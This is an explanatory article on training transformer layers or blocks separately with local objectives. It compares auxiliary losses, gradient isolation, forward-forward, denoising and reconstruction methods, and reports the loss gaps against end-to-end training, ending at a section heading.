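# Training the Parts of a Transformer Separately: Local Objectives, Composition and Modularity

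## What it means to train one part of a transformer on its own

A transformer is a neural network that takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Nearly all large language models are transformers. Engineers normally train a transformer end to end, which means they compute a single loss at the network's final output and adjust every parameter to lower it. They can instead give individual parts, such as a layer or a group of layers, their own objectives and pass little or no training signal between them. The idea is much older than the transformer. *Parallel Training of Deep Networks with Local Updates* (Laskin, Metz and colleagues, 2020) traces local learning rules back to Hebb's work of 1949.

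Interest in training the parts of a transformer separately is mostly practical. End-to-end training needs a lot of memory and fast links between the machines that share a model, and separate training reduces both needs. Some researchers also hope that parts with their own objectives will be easier to understand individually. But people use "trained separately" to describe very different arrangements, and a result about one is often not evidence about another.

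### The parts of a transformer

The network first looks up a vector for each token, the token embedding. This vector starts off the residual stream, a running vector at each token position that every later component reads from and adds to. Its width ranges from hundreds of numbers in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. Then comes a stack of layers (GPT-3 has 96), each with an attention sublayer followed by a feed-forward sublayer. If hᵢ is the stream as it leaves layer i, then

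hᵢ = hᵢ₋₁ + (attention output) + (feed-forward output)

so the stream at any depth is the original embedding plus the sum of everything the layers have written so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, point out that information persists in the stream unless a later component actively removes it by writing its negative. Their account leaves out normalisation, the rescaling that real models apply before each sublayer.

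Attention heads move information between token positions. A head computes a "value" vector at each position, takes a weighted average of these vectors over the current and earlier positions, and multiplies the result by an output matrix. The weights come from comparing a "query" vector at the receiving position with a "key" vector at each source position. A layer has several heads side by side. Textbooks usually describe their results r₁, r₂, …, rₙ as stacked into one long vector, which a single large matrix then multiplies. As Elhage and colleagues observe, cutting that matrix into one piece per head gives exactly the same output as a sum:

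W₁r₁ + W₂r₂ + … + Wₙrₙ

Attention heads in the same layer run in parallel, and none uses another's output. Each works in a small subspace, often of 64 or 128 dimensions, so two heads can write to different parts of the residual stream without interacting. This makes the head a natural candidate to train alone.

The feed-forward sublayer transforms the vector at each position independently of the other positions, typically with four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions.

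The readout, at the top of the model, is a linear map from the final vector to a score for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. The stream has the same width at every depth, so an engineer can also attach a readout halfway up. Elhage and colleagues consider a model with no layers, only an embedding and a readout. It can still make predictions, but at best it learns which token tends to follow which. Most of the methods below depend on being able to read a prediction from the stream before the final layer.

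The usual loss is next-token cross-entropy, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over many tokens. It is measured in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. A model that spreads its probability evenly over 32,000 tokens has a loss of ln 32,000, or about 10.4 nats per token. *Greedy Local Learning for Language Model Pretraining* (Moon, Zaheer and colleagues, 2026) reports a loss of 2.771 nats on held-out text for a transformer of about 125 million parameters after ordinary end-to-end training.

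Many papers report perplexity instead, which is e raised to the loss. A loss of 2.771 nats is a perplexity of about 16, roughly the uncertainty of a fair choice among 16 tokens. A fixed difference in loss is a fixed ratio in perplexity, so 0.1 nats more always means a perplexity about 10.5% higher. Figures from different papers are comparable only if they use the same unit of text. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SOLO*, report a validation perplexity of 23.15 per token and 38.30 per word for the same end-to-end model.

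### What a layer learns from backpropagation, and why it waits

Backpropagation is the procedure that tracks how much each parameter contributed to the loss. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2016), in *Decoupled Neural Interfaces using Synthetic Gradients*, write the update for layer i, with parameters θᵢ, learning rate α and final loss L, as

θᵢ ← θᵢ − α · δᵢ · ∂hᵢ/∂θᵢ, where δᵢ = ∂L/∂hᵢ

The factor ∂hᵢ/∂θᵢ describes how the layer's output changes with its own parameters, and local information is enough to compute it. The factor δᵢ describes how the final loss would change if that output changed, which depends on every layer above. Backpropagation computes it from the top down by the chain rule. In a transformer, where a layer adds some function fᵢ of the stream back to the stream, one step down looks like this:

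δᵢ₋₁ = δᵢ + δᵢ · ∂fᵢ/∂hᵢ₋₁

The term δᵢ passes down unchanged, as if layer i were absent. The term δᵢ · ∂fᵢ/∂hᵢ₋₁ corrects for what layer i does with its input. End-to-end training therefore teaches a lower layer both to improve the prediction directly and to add information to the residual stream that the layers above it can use with their current weights.

Yin and colleagues split the gradient at each layer into three factors: the error at the output, the readout that maps this error back into the residual stream, and the path back through the intervening layers. The error and the readout are the same for every layer, and only the path changes with depth. Training a part locally means replacing one or more of these factors with a substitute available closer to that part.

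Training with δᵢ makes a module (any part that trains as a unit) wait for other modules. Jaderberg and colleagues distinguish three kinds of waiting. Under forward locking, a module cannot process its input until the modules before it have run. Under update locking, it cannot change its parameters until the modules that depend on it have run forwards. Under backwards locking, it cannot change them until those modules have run both forwards and backwards. Backpropagation imposes all three. Later papers, including Yin and colleagues', often use "update locking" to mean the whole wait.

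While a layer waits for its gradient, it has to keep its activations, the intermediate values from its forward pass. This wait takes up a lot of memory and time when engineers split a deep model across p devices, each holding one stage of consecutive layers, and feed it a batch cut into M smaller pieces. In a common schedule, the first stage holds the activations of p pieces at once, and the pipeline is idle for a fraction (p − 1)/(M + p − 1) of each step. With four stages and eight pieces, the idle fraction is 3/11, or 27%. Yin and colleagues removed the wait in a 96-layer model of 1.2 billion parameters on eight devices, and peak activation memory fell from 17.4 to 2.5 GB.

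Local training also reduces traffic between devices. Ordinary pipeline training sends activations forward and gradients back. In Moon and colleagues' model of about 400 million parameters, this comes to 4 KiB per token at each boundary, or 2 KiB without the gradients. Devices also spend less time waiting, which can matter more than the reduction in traffic. When Yin and colleagues throttled the link between two stages to 1 gigabit per second, ordinary pipeline training lost 51% of its throughput, while their local method lost 1.2%. They ran their systems tests on a single machine, so the slow network was simulated.

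Jaderberg and colleagues tried to remove the wait while keeping the final loss. They attached a small model that predicts δᵢ from hᵢ immediately, and corrected the prediction once a better estimate of the gradient came back. The layers were still trained to reduce the network's final loss, but with approximate gradients. Most later work instead trains the lower layers on a loss of their own.

### Four degrees of independence

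The arrangements differ in whether the module being trained receives activations from the layers below it, gradients from the layers above it, both or neither.

The mildest change is to add auxiliary losses at inner layers and leave the gradients alone. With four layers, and a prediction after each, training minimises

w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ + w₃L₃ + w₄L₄

where the weights w set how much each loss counts. *Character-Level Language Modeling with Deeper Self-Attention* (2018) did this in an early deep transformer. Its inner losses faded out from the bottom layer upwards and were all gone halfway through training, and the work credits its auxiliary losses, these among them, with much faster convergence. Others add inner losses so that a model can stop early on easy tokens and save computation. *LayerSkip* (2024) connects all layers to one shared readout for this purpose. Applying the loss to every layer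 at every step slowed training and made the last layer less accurate, so the method switches the losses on in rotation or gradually from the top layer down.

A stricter arrangement cuts the gradients between blocks, a block being a group of consecutive layers that trains as a unit. The tool is the stop-gradient, written sg, which passes a value forward unchanged but has a derivative of zero. Löwe, O'Connor and Veeling (2019), in *Putting An End to End-to-End*, who worked on images and audio, call the resulting modules gradient-isolated. In Moon and colleagues' notation for a transformer, block k computes

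hₖ = Fₖ(sg[hₖ₋₁])

The stop-gradient does not change the forward pass. Each block below the top gets a local predictor, a small network that turns hₖ into a prediction used to compute a local loss. These predictors are discarded after training. Backpropagation still runs within each block, so with only one block the method is identical to end-to-end training.

It is easy to confuse gradient isolation with auxiliary losses, because both put a loss at several depths and both minimise a sum of those losses. Take a network of four layers in which every layer is its own block. The losses then reach the following parameters, besides the local predictor or readout that produced each one:

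| Loss | Auxiliary losses, gradients intact | Gradient-isolated blocks |
|---|---|---|
| L₁, after layer 1 | embedding, layer 1 | embedding, layer 1 |
| L₂, after layer 2 | embedding, layers 1 and 2 | layer 2 |
| L₃, after layer 3 | embedding, layers 1 to 3 | layer 3 |
| L₄, after layer 4 | embedding, layers 1 to 4 | layer 4 |

In both columns, no loss affects the layers above it, so only L₄ trains layer 4. The columns differ only in the lower layers. With gradients intact, all four losses train layer 1. Under isolation, only L₁ does, and nothing corrects layer 1 if its output is useless to layer 2.

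The distinction comes out very cleanly in the work of Chen, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *EE-LLM*, who trained early-exit models across pipeline stages. They prove that stage i gets the correct gradient for the whole weighted sum if it minimises

Lᵢ + ⟨gᵢ, xᵢ⟩

Here Lᵢ is the stage's own loss, xᵢ is the output it sends up, and gᵢ is a gradient that comes back from the stage above and accounts for every later loss. The brackets mean multiplying entry by entry and summing. Removing the bracketed term gives gradient isolation. So when an auxiliary loss speeds up training or makes an inner layer readable, that is not evidence that the layer could have trained without feedback from above, because it received that feedback throughout training.

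Gradient-isolated blocks usually train at the same time. In *Decoupled Greedy Learning of CNNs* (2019), Belilovsky, Eickenberg and Oyallon do this with convolutional networks (CNNs), the standard image classifiers of the time. Each module processes a batch and passes its output to the next module, which can start work while the first updates from its own loss. The upper modules learn from inputs that keep shifting, so their convergence proof has to assume that the outputs of the module below settle fast enough. Modules can also be trained in sequence, with each frozen before the next starts. Löwe and colleagues tried both methods on an image task and got 81.9% accuracy with simultaneous training and 79.8% in sequence, where the later modules overfitted more. But training one module of three at a time cut memory use from 7.0 to 2.5 GB.

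Blocks trained on local objectives can still share some information. Laskin and colleagues tested blocks that overlap by one layer, so that some gradient passes between neighbours. Yin and colleagues keep the stop-gradients but have every local predictor use a recent copy of the final readout, whose parameters carry information down from the top of the network. Local predictors also add computation. Moon and colleagues calculate that each predictor's extra mapping to the vocabulary takes 16% of the end-to-end training computation in the smaller model and 7% in the larger.

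Blocks in both of these arrangements still need the live network below them. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Incubation*, did away with that for image classifiers. They first train a small, shallow network end to end and freeze it. This stand-in model has as many modules as the large network they want. To train module 2 of 4, they put it in the place of the stand-in's own second module:

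S₄ ∘ S₃ ∘ M₂ ∘ S₁

The loss is computed at the end of the network, and its gradient passes back through the frozen S₄ and S₃, but only M₂ changes. M₂ therefore receives gradients from later layers, though these only stand in for the layers it will eventually feed into. The four modules can train on four machines that never communicate. Ni and colleagues then assemble the modules and fine-tune the whole model.

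The last arrangement has neither live exchange nor a stand-in. Several parties take the same starting parameters θ₀, and each continues training on its own data Dⱼ:

θⱼ = Train(θ₀, Dⱼ)

*Branch-Train-Merge* (Li, Gururangan et al., 2022) trained sets of language models this way, each for one domain such as legal or scientific text. In *FlexOlmo* (2025), each data owner starts from the same 7-billion-parameter model, trained on a trillion tokens of public text, and continues training on 50 billion tokens of its own. This is a different kind of independence, because the unit that trains is normally a whole copy of the model, and gradients may run from the final loss through every layer of that copy. The copies exchange no information while they train, so something has to join them later. *Branch-Train-MiX* (2024) keeps the feed-forward sublayers of all copies side by side as "experts", averages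 the remaining weights and then trains the combined model further, including a router that learns how to mix the experts. *KALAVAI* (2026) trains only a small router afterwards, and has to run every copy for each prediction.

### Three questions that need separate answers

A block can learn alone if it reaches a good loss with no gradient from the blocks above it. The natural measure is the loss gap, which is the held-out loss of the locally trained network minus that of the same network trained end to end, in nats per token. The main test uses gradient-isolated blocks.

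Final scores are a poor test of composition, which is whether separately trained parts work together once assembled. Blocks that train on one another's live outputs were never separate in that sense. Composition is a real question for stand-in training and separately trained copies, but a final score may not measure it. Ni and colleagues train their modules for 100 epochs (passes through the data) and then fine-tune the assembled network for another 100, which gives the parts ample opportunity to adapt to each other. Composition has to be measured before any joint training.

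Training a network's parts separately does not guarantee that the finished network is modular, with parts that have distinct functions and depend on one another only in limited ways. A stop-gradient restricts how parameters change during training but not what a layer reads from earlier layers, so layer 4 of a gradient-isolated network may rely on any detail that layer 1 wrote. Visible divisions in the architecture do not guarantee modularity either. *EMO* (2026) studies mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many parallel feed-forward sublayers, and finds that ordinary training leaves experts specialising partly in low-level patterns such as prepositions and punctuation. A subset of such experts is not much use without the others. *EMO* calls a model modular only if groups of experts work on their own and also combine into a strong general model. It tries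 to achieve both by changing how a single model is pretrained, on the view that assigning experts to fixed domains in advance and training them separately limits the model.

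## What a layer can be asked to learn without the final loss

A gradient-isolated module needs a loss that depends only on its own output. For module k, with parameters θₖ and a local predictor Aₖ with parameters φₖ, the general form is

ℒₖ(θₖ, φₖ) = average over the data of ℓ(Aₖ(hₖ), tₖ), where hₖ = Fₖ(sg[hₖ₋₁])

Here tₖ is a target and ℓ measures how far the predictor's output is from it. Training changes only θₖ and φₖ, and computing the loss never requires running a later module. The module learns from the gradient ∂ℓ/∂hₖ instead of δₖ, the gradient of the final loss. The main families of local objectives use different targets, and some also drop the predictor or change the module's input.

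### Predicting the final target early

The most direct choice is to give every module the target of the whole network. In an image classifier, this is the label y:

ℒₖ = cross-entropy(Aₖ(hₖ), y)

In a language model it is the next token, or several future tokens at once.

*LocalProp* (Grigore, Georgescu and Ionescu, 2026) used this objective in a 12-layer vision transformer, which treats patches of an image as tokens. Each layer is its own module, and its local predictor is a linear classifier applied to the average of the layer's output tokens. The training loop picks one layer, updates it and its classifier for a few steps, then moves to the next. Before this stage, the layers also pre-train locally by predicting representations of hidden patches from visible ones.

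The network reached 76.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small images in ten classes, compared with 87.3% for full backpropagation. Without the pre-training, it reached 68.6%. The gap between the network and full backpropagation was much larger on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes and larger images. The network reached 37.1% there, compared with 76.9% for full backpropagation.

Grigore and colleagues fitted a linear classifier to the output of each layer and found that the locally trained network's accuracy rose quickly over the first few layers and then plateaued, while the network trained with backpropagation kept improving through the last layer. Training layer 1 with its own linear classifier rewards it for separating the classes immediately, not for producing intermediate results that layer 5 could build on. Larger modules reduce the problem. Training four layers together raised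 CIFAR-10 accuracy to 86.2% and used 58% less memory than full backpropagation.

### Picking the true continuation out of a set of decoys

Contrastive objectives replace the label with a matching task. Greedy InfoMax, the method of Löwe and colleagues, takes a module's representation zₜ of one image patch or moment of sound and tries to identify the module's representation a few steps further on. It has to pick this out from a set that also contains representations drawn from elsewhere, the negative samples. For a distance of s steps, the loss is

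ℒ = −log [ f(zₜ₊ₛ, zₜ) / Σⱼ f(zⱼ, zₜ) ], where f(a, b) = exp(aᵀWₛb)

The matrix Wₛ is learned, and the sum runs over the true continuation and all the negative samples. With 15 negative samples, guessing at random gives a loss of ln 16, or 2.77 nats. Each module minimises its own copy of this loss, summed over several distances.

Neighbouring patches usually show the same object, and neighbouring moments of speech usually come from the same speaker. The loss therefore rewards information that persists across the input, which tends to be what a later classifier needs. But a detail confined to one patch cannot help to identify another, so the loss does not reward the module for keeping it. The result also depends on which negative samples the module is trained to reject. Löwe and colleagues limit their claim to perceptual tasks. An attempt to combine a contrastive loss with next-token prediction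 in a language model failed.

### Forward-forward and the goodness score

The forward-forward algorithm, which Geoffrey Hinton proposed in 2022, dispenses with the local predictor. Each layer gets a "goodness" score G, in the original version the squared length of its activation vector. Training shows the layer positive examples, such as an image paired with its correct label, and negative examples, such as the same image with a wrong label. The layer should give the positive examples a score above a threshold θ and the negative ones a score below it:

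ℒₖ = −log σ(G(hₖ⁺) − θ) − log σ(θ − G(hₖ⁻))

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. All layers update at once, each from its own score, and no gradient passes between them.

*The Price of Locality* (Wu, Liu and Chen, 2026) compared three groups of methods on CIFAR-10, using residual convolutional networks of 18, 24 and 56 layers. Backpropagation reached 95–96% accuracy at every depth. Local methods with richer supervision, such as a cross-entropy loss at each layer, scored about 5 to 8 percentage points lower. Forward-forward methods that rely on goodness reached only 31–42%. Most of forward-forward's shortfall in this test therefore comes from the goodness objective, since other methods without end-to-end gradients did far better.

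Wu and colleagues trace part of the problem to error signals that vary too little between examples. The gradient of the squared length ‖h‖² is 2h, so each example can only push the layer to lengthen or shorten the activation vector it already has. If two images produce nearly the same vector, they produce nearly parallel corrections, even when they belong to different classes. Backpropagation can separate the two vectors because it starts from the errors at the output, which differ between the two images.

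They measure this diversity with the effective rank of the matrix M of error signals, (tr M)²/tr(M²), where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. The effective rank is 10 if the signals spread equally over ten directions, and 1, its minimum, if they all lie along one. Their theory predicts that the total diversity across layers, after subtracting this minimum from each layer, grows with depth under backpropagation but stays bounded under forward-forward. The proof for forward-forward treats the layers' weights as independent random draws from one distribution, which is not true of a trained network, so the experiments are stronger evidence than the proof here.

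In the most useful experiment, Wu and colleagues varied how far gradients could travel by dividing a 12-layer convolutional network into blocks and letting gradients of the forward-forward loss flow within blocks but not between them.

| Layers per block | Best accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Mean effective rank |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53.0% | 2.2 |
| 2 | 58.1% | 5.1 |
| 3 | 67.6% | 4.9 |
| 4 | 72.2% | 5.1 |
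| 6 | 76.2% | 7.6 |
| 12 | 78.7% | 8.0 |
| Ordinary backpropagation | 85.7% | 31.7 |

With 12 layers per block, gradients reach the whole network but still come from the forward-forward loss. In this design, training each layer separately lowers accuracy by about 26 points compared with training all 12 as one block. The 12-layer block is still about 7 points less accurate than a network trained with the ordinary classification loss, although its results varied by 4 points between runs. Effective rank does not fully explain the differences in accuracy, because it barely changes between two and four layers per block while accuracy rises by 14 points.

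A second intervention also suggests that low diversity causes some of the loss in accuracy. Wu and colleagues altered each weight update in a 3-layer network so that it was equally strong in every available direction, without changing its overall size. Forward-forward accuracy rose from 47.4% to 57.7%, but was still 21 points below backpropagation. The shifting inputs that come with simultaneous training probably contribute to the gap too. In a small theoretical model, the loss fell quickly for about 1,000 steps, then more slowly towards a floor that depended on depth.

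Forward-forward does even worse on text. Wu and colleagues trained transformers of five sizes on web text, with more data for larger models. At 7 million parameters, perplexity was 138 with backpropagation, 166 with a cross-entropy loss at each layer and 516 with forward-forward. At 124 million parameters, the figures were 28, 42 and 258. Compared with backpropagation, the extra loss grew from about 0.2 to 0.4 nats per token for the cross-entropy method and from 1.3 to 2.2 for forward-forward. Forward-forward also stopped improving with size, as its perplexity was already 256 at 51 million parameters.

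### Removing noise from the answer

In every method so far, a module trains on the outputs of the modules below it. Denoising objectives remove this dependence too, by fixing in advance what passes between modules.

Take an input x, such as an image, and represent the correct answer as a vector y. Add random noise ε, scaled by a noise level σ (no relation to the squashing function above), to get y + σε. Module k receives the input and the noisy answer, and has to output the clean answer:

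ℒₖ = average of w(σ) · ‖Fₖ(x, y + σε) − y‖²

Each module trains on its own range of noise levels, and the weight w(σ) balances the levels. The noisy answers are easy to generate, so during training no module has to wait for another or run after it.

When the network is in use, the answer is unknown, so it begins with pure noise. The first module, trained on the noisiest range, makes a guess, and the running vector z moves part of the way towards it:

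zₖ = r · zₖ₋₁ + (1 − r) · Fₖ(x, zₖ₋₁), where r = σₖ/σₖ₋₁

If the noise level drops from 10 to 4, the new vector is 40% the old one and 60% the guess. The next module then takes over at level 4, where its training range begins.

*NoProp* (Li, Teh and Pascanu, 2025) tried a version of this with ten modules on small image sets. Its best variant scored 80.5% on CIFAR-10, compared with 79.6% for a closely matched network trained with backpropagation. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it scored 46.1% against the matched network's 47.8%. These are near ties, but the baseline is weak, since the residual networks that Wu and colleagues trained with backpropagation got above 95% on CIFAR-10.

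Shing, Koyama and Akiba (2025), in *DiffusionBlocks*, apply the idea to transformers. A transformer layer adds an update to a running vector, which has the same form as a denoising step. They divide the layers into blocks, give each block the current noise level, and assign the noise ranges so that every block handles an equal share of the training examples. Middle noise levels are the most common in training, so the blocks that handle them get narrower ranges. In image generation on CIFAR-10, this division produced clearly better images than ranges of equal width.

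A 12-layer vision transformer trained in three blocks reached 59.3% on CIFAR-100, compared with 60.3% for end-to-end training and 7.9% for Forward-forward on the same architecture. On ImageNet, Shing and colleagues tested a 24-layer diffusion transformer, which generates images by removing noise step by step. They measured quality by FID, a distance between the statistics of generated and real images, where lower is better. End-to-end training scored 12.1, two blocks 9.9, three blocks 11.1, four blocks 11.9 and six blocks 14.4. Using two to four blocks improved on end-to-end training, possibly because blocks specialise in a noise range, but six blocks of four layers each were too shallow. Diffusion suits the method because ordinary diffusion training already treats each noise level as a separate problem.

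The evidence on language is harder to interpret. Shing and colleagues split a 12-layer language model into four blocks and judged its generated text, partly by the probability that other language models assigned to it. The results were better than those of end-to-end training on one dataset and about equal on another. They did not report ordinary perplexity, which is not straightforward to compute for their method, so we can't compare its loss gap with those of other local objectives.

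Denoising modules work together without joint training because the designer fixed the interface beforehand. Li and colleagues argue that their method does not learn representations in the usual sense, because the designer has already chosen what every intermediate vector should look like. The drawback is that a module cannot build on features that an earlier module found. Only the noisy answer passes from one module to the next, and each module receives the input x afresh and has to extract everything it needs from x within its own few layers.

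### Reconstructing features in a model that already works

Another option is to train a module to preserve information. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Local Learning*, did this in language models that had already been trained end to end. Their method, LoPT, is for post-training, the further training that adapts a finished model to instructions or a particular task. It places one stop-gradient at the midpoint of the model. The upper half learns from the task loss as usual. The lower half, together with a small predictor A, learns to recover the original token embeddings h₀ from its own output h₁:

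ℒ = average of ‖A(h₁) − sg[h₀]‖²

The predictor squeezes the vector to a quarter of its width and expands it again.

Shi and colleagues tested three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on seven benchmarks. The largest effect came from fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Alpaca, a general set of 52,000 instructions. The model's average score was 64.9 before fine-tuning, 57.9 after end-to-end fine-tuning and 65.1 after LoPT. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 69.7% to 46.6% with end-to-end fine-tuning but rose to 72.1% with LoPT. LoPT helped here mostly by avoiding the damage that end-to-end fine-tuning caused. For the other two models, fine-tuned on mathematics problems, LoPT scored on average less than half a point higher than end-to-end fine-tuning. LoPT reduced peak memory by 23–36% in the matched fine-tuning runs.

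On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, LoPT scored higher on average than freezing the lower half altogether, by 1.2 points after fine-tuning and 1.6 points after reinforcement learning. But the lower half barely moved in the reinforcement-learning runs. A test of changes on that scale perturbed its parameters by about two parts in ten million, and it is hard to see how so small a change could add more than a point. The comparison also covers only one model.

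The choice of local objective made a much larger difference. When Shi and colleagues trained the lower half of the same model to predict the next token instead, the average score dropped from 70.7 to 51.5. Combining reconstruction with a next-token loss at one-hundredth of its normal weight still lowered the score to 68.6. Next-token prediction is a natural local objective for a module trained from scratch, but this lower half already supplied features that the upper half could use. Training it to predict tokens by itself seems to have overwritten them.

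In LoPT, end-to-end training had already created useful features in the lower half of the language model and fitted the upper half to them. The local objective only had to preserve those features and that fit, so LoPT does not show that the two halves can learn separately from the start. Reconstruction would probably be a poor objective for a new model, because the residual stream carries the token embeddings upwards by default and the lower half could satisfy much of the objective by adding almost nothing.

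### The record in image classification, and the effect of width

Much of the older evidence for local training comes from convolutional image classifiers rather than transformers. In 2019, Belilovsky and colleagues found that eleven-layer networks could come close to backpropagation when each layer trained greedily on its own loss. Mansur and Zylberberg (2026) point out in *Increasing Width Allows Greedy Layer-Wise Training to Rival End-to-End Backpropagation* that this needed local predictors with several layers of their own. Decoupled greedy learning followed in 2019–2020, and other work got good results with modules that spanned several layers or overlapped. Local methods still tended to fall further behind backpropagation as networks became deeper.

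Mansur and Zylberberg asked whether wider layers could make up for the missing gradients. They trained four- and eight-layer convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 without labels, using the Barlow Twins objective. This objective rewards features that agree between two distorted versions of each image and do not duplicate one another. In the greedy runs, they trained the layers one after another. To test the features, they classified each test image by a vote among the 200 training images with the most similar features.

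| Width of the four-layer network | End-to-end | Greedy |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 67.7% | 63.6% |
| 4× | 75.9% | 72.0% |
| 8× | 77.3% | 75.4% |
| 16× | 77.8% | 77.0% |
| 32× | 75.4% | 78.3% |

The gap between greedy and end-to-end training closed at 16 times the original width, and greedy training was ahead at 32 times. Widening the eight-layer network 16-fold added 12 points to greedy training and only 0.1 to end-to-end training. A wide layer has room to keep features that don't help with its own loss, which may explain why later layers lose less.

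The reversal is weaker than it appears in the table. End-to-end accuracy in the widest network peaked early and then declined, and a different learning-rate schedule raised the final accuracy to 77.1%. With another self-supervised loss, SimCLR, end-to-end training kept a slight lead at every width. Wider networks also need many more parameters. The number in a convolutional layer grows with the square of its width, so a network 32 times wider has roughly 1,000 times as many.

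The result also might not carry over to language models, even apart from the difference in architecture. The widest greedy network classified images better than its end-to-end counterpart but had a higher Barlow Twins loss. That may not matter for an image encoder, because the training loss is only a means to good features. But a language model's training loss directly measures how well it predicts text, so a network with a higher loss would be worse at its main task.

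### Features that later layers can use

A local objective can fail to train a layer to extract features that the network needs. Suppose an image has two yes-or-no features, each present half the time and independent of the other, and the correct label is "same" if they agree and "different" if they do not. Even given both features, a linear predictor cannot reach a lower cross-entropy loss than a 50/50 guess. If layer 1 is trained with a linear predictor and cannot compute the comparison itself, extracting the two features does not lower its local loss, although layer 2 could combine them to predict the label perfectly.

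Adding a hidden layer to the predictor lets it make the comparison, which creates the reward. Deeper local predictors and larger blocks help because they let a module's loss reflect what later computation could do with its features. The local gradient ∂ℓ/∂hₖ is a good substitute for δₖ to the extent that the local predictor uses hₖ as the rest of the network will. However, a larger predictor takes more compute to train, and one as deep as the remaining network would save very little.

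A good local objective therefore has to reward features that will be useful to later layers, not only those that are useful now. InfoPro does this by rewarding the module for keeping information about its input as well as for predicting the target. Keeping information is not enough by itself, because a layer that copied its input would keep everything but leave all the work to the layers above. Another method is to train the module to imitate a layer of an already trained teacher, whose features are known to support the layers above it.

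## How far locally trained language models fall short

The loss gap measures how much worse a locally trained language model does than its end-to-end counterpart. It is the held-out loss of the locally trained model minus that of the counterpart. A gap of 0.05 nats per token means about 5% higher perplexity.

### What the two runs should share

The gap between local and end-to-end training is informative only if the two runs are otherwise alike. Both should end with the same network, so the local run's loss has to be measured at the final readout, with every local predictor removed. Both should also train on the same number of tokens and use the same amount of computation, but these two conditions conflict because local predictors need extra computation. If computation is held equal, the end-to-end run can train on more text or use a larger model. Almost all the figures below are for equal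 tokens, which favors local training. Tuning can bias the comparison against local training if experimenters choose learning rates that suit end-to-end training and use them for both runs.

### Faster training but a worse best loss in small transformers

In 2020, Laskin and colleagues tested local updates on a transformer with four layers and about 6 million parameters. They trained it on LM1B, a standard collection of about a billion words, and stopped every run after 50 million sequences of 128 tokens. They compared backpropagation with training each layer alone, two blocks of two layers, or overlapping blocks. They tuned each method separately, trying batch sizes up to 524,288 and dozens of optimiser settings.

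Speed was measured in sequential computation, meaning the operations that must happen one after another even when every example and every layer has its own processor. Backpropagation takes each batch up through all four layers and back down. With local losses, the four layers can work at the same time on different batches. Local methods reached a loose target of 5.0 nats with about a quarter of the sequential computation that backpropagation needed. For targets of 4.0 and 3.9 nats, only the overlapping blocks reduced it to about half. Most runs never reached 3.8 nats.

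These speedups are estimates from operation counts, which seem to understate the compute used by the local predictors. In the small model, a readout from 128 dimensions to 8,000 tokens has about a million weights, more than a whole layer. Yet the estimated compute for a predictor is only about a twelfth of a layer's. Counting the predictors' compute in full would reduce the speedup substantially.

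The final quality of the models does not depend on these estimates. Moon and colleagues list the best validation losses from that work, for the small transformer and a larger one:

| Training method | 4 layers, width 128 | 6 layers, width 512 |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 3.62 | 3.62 |
| Overlapping blocks | 3.66 | 3.68 |
| Two blocks | 3.73 | 3.65 |
| Three blocks | not listed | 3.68 |
| Each layer alone | 3.76 | 3.80 |

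The two columns use different vocabularies, so losses can be compared only within a column. Training each layer alone raised the loss by 0.14 nats in the small model and 0.18 in the larger one. Laskin and colleagues attribute part of the shortfall to the fixed number of examples, and part to local training using the network's capacity less well. To test capacity, they trained an image classifier on random labels, which it could only memorise, and the locally trained version memorised fewer.

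### The gap at 125 and 400 million parameters

Moon and colleagues measured the gap in larger models and under conditions closer to ordinary pretraining. They trained 12-layer models with 125M parameters and 24-layer models with 400M, all using the architecture of Llama, Meta's family of language models. They used 20 tokens of educational web text per parameter, a ratio that earlier work found to be about optimal for end-to-end training. The smaller models trained on 2.7 billion tokens and the larger ones on 7.5 billion.

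They divided each model into one, two or four blocks of equal depth, where one block is ordinary end-to-end training. Every block except the last had a local predictor of one of three designs. The MLP predictor is a feed-forward sublayer followed by a readout. The transformer predictor puts a full transformer layer in front of that. The third design uses transformer predictors throughout, but has the first block predict the next two tokens instead of one. These are the resulting gaps, in nats per token:

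| Model | End-to-end loss | Blocks | MLP predictor | Transformer predictor | Transformer predictor, two tokens at first block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125M | 2.771 | 2 | +0.046 | +0.028 | +0.017 |
| 125M | 2.771 | 4 | +0.132 | +0.078 | +0.074 |
| 400M | 2.418 | 2 | +0.041 | +0.032 | +0.027 |
| 400M | 2.418 | 4 | +0.112 | +0.075 | +0.062 |

For the 400M model, the end-to-end loss of 2.418 corresponds to a perplexity of about 11.2. The best result with four blocks adds 0.062 nats, which raises perplexity by 6% to about 11.9. With two blocks, the increase is under 3%. The worst case in the table, four blocks with MLP predictors at 125M, raises perplexity by 14%.

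The gap more than doubles between two and four blocks with every predictor, but the number of boundaries rises from one to three, so the gap per boundary changes little. It goes from 0.046 to 0.044 nats with the MLP predictor at 125M, and from 0.032 to 0.025 with the transformer predictor at 400M. In this range, the damage from each additional boundary seems to add up without compounding.

The effect of model size is less clear. With four blocks, all three gaps are smaller at 400M than at 125M, although with the plain transformer predictor the difference is only 0.003 nats. With two blocks, two of the three gaps are larger at 400M. The blocks of the 400M model are also twice as deep, which could explain some of the improvement with four blocks. Two sizes are too few to predict what would happen with billions of parameters. When Wu and colleagues trained each layer alone with a cross-entropy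 loss, the gap grew with model size.

Each figure in the table comes from a single run. Moon and colleagues estimate the noise at about 0.0025 nats, based on two 125M runs with identical settings but different data order, whose gaps were 0.017 and 0.020. One pair of runs is weak evidence for that estimate, but the main effects are many times larger. All methods shared one set of training settings at each size, so tuning the local runs separately might narrow the gap a little.

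Replacing the MLP predictor with a transformer predictor closes 22% to 41% of the gap. This fits the argument that a local loss works better when the predictor can use a block's features much as the later layers would. But the transformer predictor is also larger and uses more compute, so the comparison does not show how much of the improvement comes from attention.

### Representation myopia

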